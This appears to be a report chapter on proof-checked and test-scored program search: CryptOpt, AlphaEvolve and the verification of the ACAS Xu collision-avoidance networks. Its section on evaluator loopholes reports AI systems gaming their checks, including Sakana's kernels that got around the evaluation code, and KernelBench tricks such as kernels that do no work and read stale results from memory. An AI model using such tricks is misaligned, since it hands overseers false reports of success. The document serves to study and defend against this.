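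CryptOpt works partly because it tries only changes that should preserve the answer. Kuepper and colleagues also tested STOKE, an older search tool that can make changes that alter the answer, such as deleting an instruction. It ran for more than three days without writing correct versions of these functions from scratch. When they used it to improve compiled code instead, it mostly ran out of time or produced broken programs. Its one success was still 73 percent slower than CryptOpt's version. However, CryptOpt cannot discover a new algorithm, because it only reorders and replaces the instructions of an old one.

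### How the checker vets the winner

At the end of the search, an equivalence checker compares the fastest program with the one Fiat Cryptography supplied. It runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers, so a register might contain "x + y" rather than 12. The checker rewrites each expression in a standard form, so that (x + y) + z and z + (y + x) become identical. If the final expressions match, both programs give the same answer for every input.

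The theorem also requires the program to change no memory except its outputs and working space, and to restore the registers that other code relies on. A program that saved time by violating either requirement would fail the check.

Checking took 0.29 seconds for Curve25519 multiplication and about five minutes for the longest function, which belongs to an encryption scheme called SIKEp434.

Kuepper and colleagues proved in Coq that the checker never accepts a program that computes something different. Users therefore don't have to trust CryptOpt's search or a C compiler to translate the arithmetic correctly. They still have to trust Coq, the mathematical definition of the arithmetic and a formal description of the processor's instructions. They also have to trust the tools that turn the checked assembly into machine code and the Coq checker into a program they can run. The developers keep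 the verified assembly in Fiat Cryptography's code repository, according to the CryptOpt project page.

### CryptOpt against compilers

Kuepper and colleagues compared CryptOpt with GCC and Clang on ten processors, six from Intel and four from AMD. The compilers translated C code that Fiat Cryptography had generated, with their strongest standard optimisations switched on. On average, CryptOpt's code was 1.74 times as fast as GCC's and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's. The gains for multiplication varied widely:

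| Scheme | Instructions | Speed relative to GCC | Speed relative to Clang |
|---|---|---|---|
| secp256k1 (Bitcoin) | 228 | 2.62 | 1.80 |
| P-256 | 206 | 2.61 | 1.70 |
| P-224 | 227 | 2.52 | 1.54 |
| P-384 | 580 | 2.49 | 1.45 |
| SIKEp434 | 968 | 2.43 | 1.70 |
| Poly1305 | 73 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| Curve25519 | 173 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Curve448 | 550 | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| P-521 | 575 | 0.97 | 1.30 |

GCC produced slightly faster code for Curve448 and P-521. Kuepper and colleagues suspect that a small change to such long programs affects speed too little to guide the search. This can't be the whole explanation, because the SIKEp434 program is much longer and still ran 2.43 times as fast as GCC's version. Carries probably matter too. The code for P-256 handles carries constantly, which compilers do badly, whereas the code for Curve25519 and Curve448 leaves spare bits in each limb and so carries less often.

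### CryptOpt against experts

For the comparison with experts, Kuepper and colleagues timed a larger task, four multiplications of a point on the curve. In some versions, they replaced the existing arithmetic with CryptOpt's and left the surrounding code as it was. These are averages over the ten processors:

| Scheme | Code | Thousands of cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Curve25519 | HACL*, expert assembly | 452 |
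| Curve25519 | OpenSSL, expert assembly | 455 |
| Curve25519 | OpenSSL with CryptOpt's arithmetic | 461 |
| Curve25519 | sandy2x, expert assembly | 486 |
| secp256k1 | Bitcoin library with CryptOpt's arithmetic | 527 |
| secp256k1 | Bitcoin library, expert C | 530 |
| secp256k1 | Bitcoin library, expert assembly | 547 |

On Curve25519, the expert-written HACL* code still needed about 2 percent fewer cycles than the best CryptOpt version. The HACL* code interleaves two arithmetic operations to keep more of the processor busy, a technique CryptOpt did not support.

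On secp256k1, CryptOpt's code was about 4 percent faster than the experts' assembly, but less than 1 percent faster than the Bitcoin library's expert-written C code compiled with an ordinary compiler. The much larger 2.62-fold gain over GCC was measured on Fiat Cryptography's C code, which is probably much harder for compilers to handle than the Bitcoin library's.

The results varied by processor. On Intel chips of the 11th, 12th and 13th generations, CryptOpt's versions were the fastest for both schemes. The 12th generation was a major redesign, and experts had not adapted their existing code to it. Kuepper and colleagues expect handwritten code to be the fastest again once experts update it. Until then, anyone with the new chip can rerun the search.

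Code written by experts can also be verified. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon does this for its library s2n-bignum. Some functions have both a fast version and a slower one that is easier to verify. Researchers prove the slow version correct, then prove that the fast one gives the same results. The library's 615 routines have 860,000 lines of correctness proofs. CryptOpt's main advantage is therefore that it saves expert labour, since nobody has to write a new proof for each program it checks.

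### What the proof leaves out

CryptOpt measures speed on a real processor, but the proof relies on a formal description of a processor, and that description could be wrong. It covers only a few dozen instructions, which makes it easier to review.

The theorem also doesn't cover how long the program takes. Mazzucato and colleagues give the example of a program that compares a secret key with a guess, byte by byte, and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker who times the program can therefore find the key one byte at a time. An eight-byte key would take at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses, instead of up to 2^64. A safer program always compares every byte. The two programs always give the same answer, so a proof of equivalence cannot distinguish them.

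Kuepper and colleagues give a separate argument that CryptOpt's code does not leak secrets this way. The original program has no branches and accesses only fixed memory locations, and none of CryptOpt's changes makes branches or memory accesses depend on a secret. The checker supports this argument by rejecting programs that contain jumps. But the argument also assumes that each instruction takes the same time whatever numbers it handles, which depends on the processor.

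Mazzucato and colleagues proved a timing property for some of Amazon's routines. If two runs have the same public inputs, they access the same places in memory and take the same branches, even if the secrets differ. This is stronger than an informal argument, but the model does not predict the exact number of clock cycles and leaves out other signals, such as power consumption.

CryptOpt's proofs cover only multiplication and squaring. About a third of the bugs that Erbsen and colleagues collected were in the elliptic-curve formulas or the cryptographic operations built on them, so correct arithmetic code would not have prevented those bugs. Proofs can cover more than arithmetic. *Formalization of security* (2026) mentions a project that used Fiat Cryptography in a verified server that runs directly on the hardware.

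### Proof as a fitness test

Adam Chlipala, an MIT computer scientist who worked on both Fiat Cryptography and CryptOpt, argued in 2026 that formal verification could improve evolutionary search in general. Natural selection may need an animal's whole lifetime to reveal a weakness. Mate choice based on visible signs of fitness gives faster feedback, but those signs can miss serious flaws, as software tests can. A proof could provide feedback almost immediately and cover every situation a program might face.

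Chlipala thinks this could make AI both more capable and safer. A search could improve AI agents quickly while proving that each new version meets its specification. Competing teams could also adopt one another's improvements without trusting each other, because they could check the proofs themselves.

CryptOpt supports only part of this argument. Its search selects programs by speed, and the checker verifies only the final one, so the checker does not guide the search. It could not easily do so, because it only accepts or rejects a program and does not show which of two incorrect programs is closer to correct.

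Checking every candidate could also be slow. At five minutes each, checking all 200,000 candidates for SIKEp434 multiplication would take about two years. For Curve25519 multiplication it would take only about 16 hours, so checking every candidate is more practical for short programs.

The task was also unusually well suited to verification. A few lines of mathematics determine the right answer for every input, so the specification left no gap for the search to exploit. The programs have no loops or branches, so it is possible to decide whether two of them are equivalent, which no program can do for programs in general. The researchers also designed the checker and the search together, so that the checker could handle every kind of change the search could make. A search that invented new algorithms would soon produce correct programs that this checker could not verify.

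Chlipala suggested that a language model could propose the changes instead, and a verified checker could vet each one. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a similar method that does not need a specially designed checker. An AI agent writes a faster program and a proof that it is equivalent to the old one, and Lean checks the proof.

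The agents found faster, proven versions of 156 out of 189 small functions. One function found the longest rising sequence in a list by trying every combination. The agent's version stored intermediate results in a table and ran more than 4,000 times as fast. CryptOpt's small changes could not have produced this version. The median speedup, though, was only about 12 percent.

Ye and colleagues also had AI agents translate 17 real applications into Lean and then improve them. The agents produced 92 functions, with proofs, that were faster than the Lean translations. Of 51 typical uses of the applications, 47 sped up, and the average speedup across all 51 was 12 percent. But only 15 of the 92 functions were faster than their counterparts in the original programs, written in languages such as C and Rust. The proofs also take the Lean translations as their starting point, and only tests had checked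 that these matched the originals.

This method removes the need for a specially designed checker, but it still needs a complete specification. The old program, including any bugs, serves as that specification. A new kind of AI agent has no older version that already behaves safely, so someone would have to define safe behaviour first. Chlipala acknowledges that this problem is unsolved but is optimistic that researchers will solve it.

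## AlphaEvolve: evolutionary search scored by tests

CryptOpt's winning programs could be proved correct because a few lines of mathematics define the right answer. Most design problems have no such definition, so developers usually judge candidates by running them. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, and an evaluator runs and scores each new version.

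### How the search works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what the user has to supply: a starting program, marks around the parts that may change, and an evaluator, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
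2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage of code to find and a passage to replace it with.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The new program joins the database with its scores.

The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps others that differ from them, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. To save time, the evaluator can start with easy tests and drop any program that does badly on them. The 2025 version used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one that made many suggestions and a stronger one that occasionally made better ones.

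CryptOpt and older evolutionary searches change candidates at random, whereas a language model can make the kinds of changes a programmer would try. AlphaEvolve's forerunner, FunSearch, also used language models, but it evolved only single functions of at most 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files using thousands of suggestions. The evolution matters as well as the model, since results were clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of building on earlier successes.

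For mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve often evolves a program that searches for the answer, rather than the answer itself. Each program receives the best answer so far and a fixed time to improve it, such as 1,000 seconds. One slow request to the language model can therefore produce a fast search through millions of candidates, as Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*.

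### A proved result: multiplying matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications of numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 in the ordinary way. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, using complex numbers.

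Such methods also work on larger matrices when applied repeatedly. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the new method needs about 255 million multiplications, compared with about 282 million for Strassen's.

The method is easy to prove correct without trusting the search that found it. Each of its 48 products multiplies a combination of entries from the first matrix by a combination from the second. Anyone can expand these products and check the resulting 4,096 coefficients against the definition of matrix multiplication. A check that used rounded arithmetic could accept a method that was correct to only ten decimal places, so the evaluator first rounds every coefficient in the method to a whole or half number.

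Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) have since improved the algorithm in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. Their version needs no complex numbers and uses fewer additions. They also mention that someone had announced a similar result earlier, which weakens DeepMind's claim to the first improvement in 56 years.

AlphaEvolve beat the best known methods for multiplying matrices of 14 sizes, but for 3×3 matrices it only matched the record of 23 multiplications. Across more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent.

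### Tested results: data centres and chips

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory, any processor time it still has free is wasted. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula that ranks the available machines for each job by how much of their free processor time and memory the job would use.

The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, and rolled it out across Google's data centres, where measurements matched the simulation's results. On average, the formula recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise go to waste.

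Nobody proved that the formula is the best one, or that it will keep its advantage if workloads change. Novikov and colleagues call its decisions "effectively correct by construction" because Borg first works out which machines can run a job, and the formula only ranks those machines. A bad formula could therefore waste capacity but not send a job to a machine without enough memory. This argument is informal and depends on Borg's own checks being right.

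AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. The change had to pass what Novikov and colleagues call "robust verification methods", and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. The paper does not say whether these methods included a formal proof. The gain was modest, since the software that turns the chip's design code into circuits independently found the same simplification, though later in the design process.

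The checks were more extensive for FlashAttention, a program that does the central calculation in many language models. AlphaEvolve made one version 32 percent faster. During the search, the evaluator compared every candidate with the original program on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

### Results in 2026

The fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps, and the ordinary method has an exponent of 3. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered the best known upper limit on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

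An earlier theorem turned the task into an optimisation problem, in which any set of numbers that meets certain constraints gives a valid limit on ω. The researchers wrote a new program to search for a set of about seven million such numbers, and AlphaEvolve then improved the program. AlphaEvolve's improvements accounted for about 40 percent of the gain. Dupont and colleagues thought larger gains would probably need new mathematical ideas.

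They were right, and the ideas came within two months. In October, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, an improvement about 750 times as large as theirs. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) attributes the result to new ideas, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm that achieves the same bound. In 2025, Georgiev and colleagues had similarly described AlphaEvolve as good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

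Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to quantum computing in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*. Language models proposed circuits, and a separate evaluator verified and scored them. In seven of eight tasks, the new circuits needed fewer qubits (the units of quantum memory) and fewer Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive basic operation) than the best earlier designs. In the eighth task, the search found a new way to organise a calculation used in number theory.

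*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source alternative to DeepMind's software. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

### When the evaluator has a loophole

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. One cause was that the evaluator checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere.

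Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2) passes because it is zero at 0.1 and 0.2 and positive at every other point checked, but it is negative between 0.1 and 0.2. A search will tend to find such functions if going below zero improves the score, though a person choosing functions for other reasons might rarely come across one.

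The evaluator must also guide the search. One of the 67 problems asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. An evaluator that only counts touching pairs gives a near miss the same score as an arrangement that is far from a solution. Georgiev and colleagues got better results faster by scoring the distances between cylinders. But a small distance is not contact, so this evaluator also needs a strict final check for contact.

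The best-known failure of this kind involved the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It used evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company said that some ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used AI library. The original report described its collection of kernels as "verified".

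The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some of the kernels turned out to be bogus after a user examined them. Kowatek's news report *Sakana walks back claims* mentions a user who measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up. It also quotes Lucas Beyer of OpenAI, who found a subtle error in the code and thought Sakana should have been suspicious when two rounds of timing gave wildly different results.

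Sakana admitted that the system had found ways around the checks in its evaluation code. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised, said it had made the evaluator more robust, and promised to revise its paper and results.

Kernels are especially prone to this because a program that does no work is very fast. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a standard test of AI-written kernels, lists several common tricks. In one, the kernel does nothing, and the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds the right answer from an earlier calculation. In another, the AI's code includes a kernel but never runs it, and calls an existing library instead.

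The older evolutionary searches that Lehman and colleagues described found loopholes through random changes. A language model can deliberately change hundreds of lines of code, which probably makes both real improvements and loopholes easier to find.

### Making the evaluator harder to fool

Developers usually respond first by making the evaluator stricter. Sakana said its changes would eliminate "many" of the loopholes. Developers can't promise much more than that, because a patch closes only the loopholes that people have found. The Stanford lab also recommends checking whether a claimed speed is plausible, which would have cast doubt on Sakana's largest figures.

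Researchers can also keep some tests hidden from the search, as Google did with its recent workloads. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses this method to study the problem across thousands of attempts by AI agents to improve code. It compares the agents' scores on a test that takes little compute with their results on more realistic tasks that they could not see. Hidden tests reveal when a program has merely adapted to the visible ones, but they don't catch faults that neither set covers.

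Writing a good evaluator can take experts a long time. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, and in one simple case the language model cost only a few dollars. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead to valid solutions. People often noticed a missing constraint only after seeing the first results.

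Exact arithmetic removes loopholes caused by rounding. Dupont and colleagues searched with ordinary rounded numbers, then converted the best solution to fractions and recalculated everything exactly. Logarithms are rarely exact fractions, so they replaced each one with a fraction slightly too high or too low, whichever made the constraints harder to meet. This step was practical because a theorem already guaranteed that any numbers meeting the constraints give a valid limit, but no such theorem exists for a data-centre scheduler.

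Human review can cover what the evaluator leaves out, but it needs experts and a result they can understand. Google chose AlphaEvolve's short formula over a neural network trained by trial and error partly because engineers can read the formula, predict what it will do and correct it if something goes wrong.

The strongest response is a formal proof, and the Kakeya problem illustrates both its value and its cost. In one version of the problem, coordinates are remainders after division by a prime number p, and the aim is to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

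p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the space.

The evaluator had tested the construction on many primes, but it could not test them all because there are infinitely many. So Georgiev and colleagues gave the construction to Deep Think, an AI reasoning system, which wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language. Another system, AlphaProof, then turned this into a proof that Lean accepted.

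In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula for the number of points, so the mathematicians couldn't compare Deep Think's answer with the sizes they had calculated. They checked the proof by hand, and did the same in five dimensions. AI systems have become far better at formal proof since then, so checking these proofs would probably be easier now.

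A proof can also be part of the evaluator. Ordinary computers can simulate only small or special quantum programs, so most large ones can't be tested until better quantum computers exist. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes teams of AI agents that write quantum programs to formal specifications and prove in Lean both that each program is correct and how many resources it needs to run. Because Lean also checks the resource use, a program can't get a good score by exploiting errors in how that use is measured.

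The agents reduced the resources needed for one kind of quantum arithmetic by a factor of 290, and for simulations relevant to fusion energy, light-driven chemistry and drug metabolism by factors of 11, 8 and 2.5. The researchers first had to build a library of quantum programs in Lean. People still have to trust the specifications and the rules for calculating resource use, and a proof about a program doesn't guarantee that a future quantum computer will run it without errors.

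### When is a test score enough?

A test score is enough for Google's scheduler because mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. Google wanted to waste less computing power, could measure the waste directly, and could return to the old formula if the new one did worse. For the 48-multiplication method, the test was a complete check, so a separate proof would have added little.

Test scores are much weaker evidence when rare failures matter, because tests can easily miss them. Evolutionary search can also make such failures more likely. Code that handles rare inputs takes time to run, so if the score rewards speed and the tests never include those inputs, a program without that code scores better than one with it.

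Gu and colleagues point out that a quantum circuit can omit parts needed only for rare inputs, as long as the application tolerates some errors and the designers limit the chance of failure. In encryption software the same omission could be disastrous, because an attacker will look for an input that fails. A chip also needs stronger evidence of correctness than a scheduler, because its maker can't easily change the circuit after manufacture.

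Limiting what a search controls can make it safer without a full proof. Google's engineers used the search only to rank machines, while Borg still determined which machines were suitable. The black-box simplex architecture, with its verified backup controller, applies a similar idea to riskier systems. This division is simplest when safety and performance depend on separate decisions. It is harder when steering a vehicle, because the same command determines both how efficiently the vehicle travels and whether it hits something.

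## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers have tried to verify a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A neural network is a long list of numbers adjusted during training, with no readable logic on which to base a proof.

Engineers first built ACAS Xu as a table of precomputed scores for each piece of advice in a very large number of situations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for the certified computers on aircraft. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, reducing the memory needed to less than 3 megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the compressed system performed as well as the table in simulations.

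The system chooses one of 45 networks based on its own previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude (nine possibilities). The network then receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 adjustable parameters.

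Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. For a regulator, this is weaker evidence about a network than about a table, because people can check all of a table's finitely many entries, while a network also responds to every value in between. A network's output can also change abruptly. *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) shows a network that classified a red traffic light as green after a single pixel changed.

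### A safety property as inequalities

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. The third is that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not answer "clear of conflict". Its input conditions are:

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800
−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
ψ ≥ 3.10
v_own ≥ 980
v_int ≥ 960

Here ρ is the distance in feet, and θ is the direction of the intruder in radians, so it is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. The intruder's relative heading, ψ, would be π (about 3.14) if it were flying in exactly the opposite direction. The speeds are in feet per second. For every input that meets these conditions, some other advice must score lower than "clear of conflict":

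min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right) < y_clear

To prove this, a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the five conditions but for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score or ties for it. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, the property holds.

### Splitting each unit into two cases

Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs z if z is positive (the unit is active) and 0 otherwise (the unit is inactive). Both cases are linear, so the whole network is linear once a verifier has fixed the case for every unit. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can then determine whether a counterexample exists.

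A small network, based on an example from Katz and colleagues, has one input x and two units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). Its output is y = a + b. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the property is that y never exceeds 1. A verifier can look for a counterexample in four cases:

| Unit a | Unit b | Possible x | Output y | Can y exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x | No |
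| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | No |
| Active | Active | 0 only | 0 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 only | 0 | No |

No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds. If the limit were 0.5 instead of 1, the first case would give counterexamples such as x = 0.75.

A network with n units has 2^n cases, so the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network give about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT puzzles into networks, so no known method is fast on every network.

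The Reluplex algorithm avoids most of the splitting. It starts with trial values that may break some of the rules, for example by giving a unit an output that does not match its input, and fixes these violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases, active and inactive, only after repairing that unit five times. It also tracks the range each value can take. If a unit's input must lie between 2 and 7, for example, the unit must be active and does not need to be split. After Reluplex had split about 10 percent of the units, these ranges often determined which case applied to each of the others.

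### What Reluplex found

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: "clear" scores below a set limit | 45 | 41 hold, 4 undecided | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 holds, 35 fail | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | All hold | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: not "clear" | 42 | All hold | 3.5 |
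| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Holds | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Holds | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Undecided | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Fails | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Holds | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Holds | 5.5 |

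For the third property, Reluplex split units about 52,000 times across 42 networks, a tiny share of the possible cases. On eight simpler problems with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

The eighth property failed because the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown the difference, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it. The 35 failures of the second property were due to a fault in the specification. Katz and colleagues judged them acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away.

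Verifiers can also measure how often a property fails. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) computes sound bounds on the share of inputs that violate the second property. For three networks, its method brought the bounds within 0.7 percentage points of each other in an hour, while an exact calculation took at least four hours. The method assumes that all inputs in the range are equally likely, which is not true in real flights.

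### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best verifiers calculate bounds on each layer's outputs and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. In the two-unit example, each unit outputs between 0 and 1, so a simple calculation shows only that y is at most 2. If the verifier splits the inputs at x = 0, one unit outputs 0 in each half, so the bound falls to 1. Graphics chips can calculate many such bounds at once.

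The competition's ACAS Xu test has 186 cases, which check the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Three verifiers solved every case within the limit of 116 seconds per case. They found that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. One of them, PyRAT, took only a second or two on many cases.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 percent. However, 1,080 of these were about sentence classifiers with only 4,000 parameters. Its results on other tasks show that size alone does not determine difficulty:

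| Task | Parameters | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Keeping a power grid within its limits | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| Small image-recognition transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Sorting photographs into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Frontier models are far larger than VGG-16. Most developers don't publish their models' sizes, but Kimi K2, an openly released language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many. The questions about VGG-16 also concerned only whether limited changes to the pixels of particular images could change the classification, not whether the network classifies images correctly in general. Nobody has a set of inequalities that separates a language model's harmful answers from its harmless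 ones.

Some training methods make networks easier to verify but less accurate. One network in the competition was trained to resist changes of about 3 percent in every pixel. It classified only 57 percent of the images in a standard test correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35 percent of the test images would still be classified correctly after any such change.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months using Claude Code, an AI that did most of the work. Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers.

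That record is less reassuring than a proof that Lean has accepted. A verifier that reports a failure has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers can check by running the network, but no certificate is required for a report of success. Such a report counts as correct unless another verifier finds a counterexample. For the 200 questions about transformers, a tool called ACT reported that every property held, while the winner could settle only 123. Nobody found a counterexample, but the designers of this test had removed the images for which counterexamples were easy to find. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other tasks. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs of success. Until then, users have to trust the whole verifier, whereas Lean users can rely on a small kernel.

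### Exact numbers and computer numbers

Most verifiers model a network using exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the usual 64-bit format, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 10^16 + 1. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that the order of operations can therefore change a network's output. A proof about the exact network may not apply to the program on the aircraft.

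An attacker can exploit this difference. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that broke properties a verifier had declared proven. They also built networks that made another kind of verifier give wrong results. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and its developers acknowledge that their precautions against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct answer.

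The competition's organisers now run every proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment. A counterexample that misses the required output by up to 0.0001 still earns points but does not count as evidence against a verifier that reported success. This makes the judging consistent, but a different computer might give a different answer in a borderline case.

### From one answer to a whole encounter

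Even a perfect proof of the third property would give little assurance that the system prevents collisions. The property covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so if they are at the same altitude, they have less than a second before they collide. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. To prove that the system prevents collisions, researchers have to account for how the aircraft move and how the advice changes from second to second.

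Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of situations to check. Then they worked backwards, one second at a time, from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude. The rounded system would be safe if no path led back to a starting position outside its range of about 60,000 feet.

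Within a minute, the method found paths that also led to near-collisions in the original system, which does not use rounding. In one, a fast intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its way. Following the networks' advice to turn took it back into the intruder's path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder's direction passed from −π to π, which are the same direction but very different numbers as network inputs.

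Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, Bak and Tran found only about one near-collision per 21 million simulations. In every near-collision the simulations found, the aircraft was flying at 343 feet per second or less, but their method found one at 964. When the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe for every intruder speed in its operating range. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The method works for networks of any size because it only has to run them, but a network with many inputs would have too many situations to check.

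The networks were an early prototype, so these failures do not show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe. The proof for fast aircraft also does not cover sensor errors, a slow response by the pilot or an intruder that turns. An earlier study of a simpler system, Horizontal CAS, allowed for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay. However, it fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second and still took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran proved their rounded system safe at the same two speeds in about a minute on a large server, but without any of those complications.

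Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, obtained guarantees without a time limit by dividing the proof in two. One of their examples is a car that follows another at a safe distance. If it is closing in at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to match the other car's speed. A "control envelope" defines what the car may do in each situation. Full braking is always allowed, and any other action is allowed only if the car could still brake in time afterwards. Researchers first prove that a car that stays within the envelope never crashes, however long the trip. A verifier then only has to prove that the network always chooses a permitted action, which it can do without reasoning about the whole trip.

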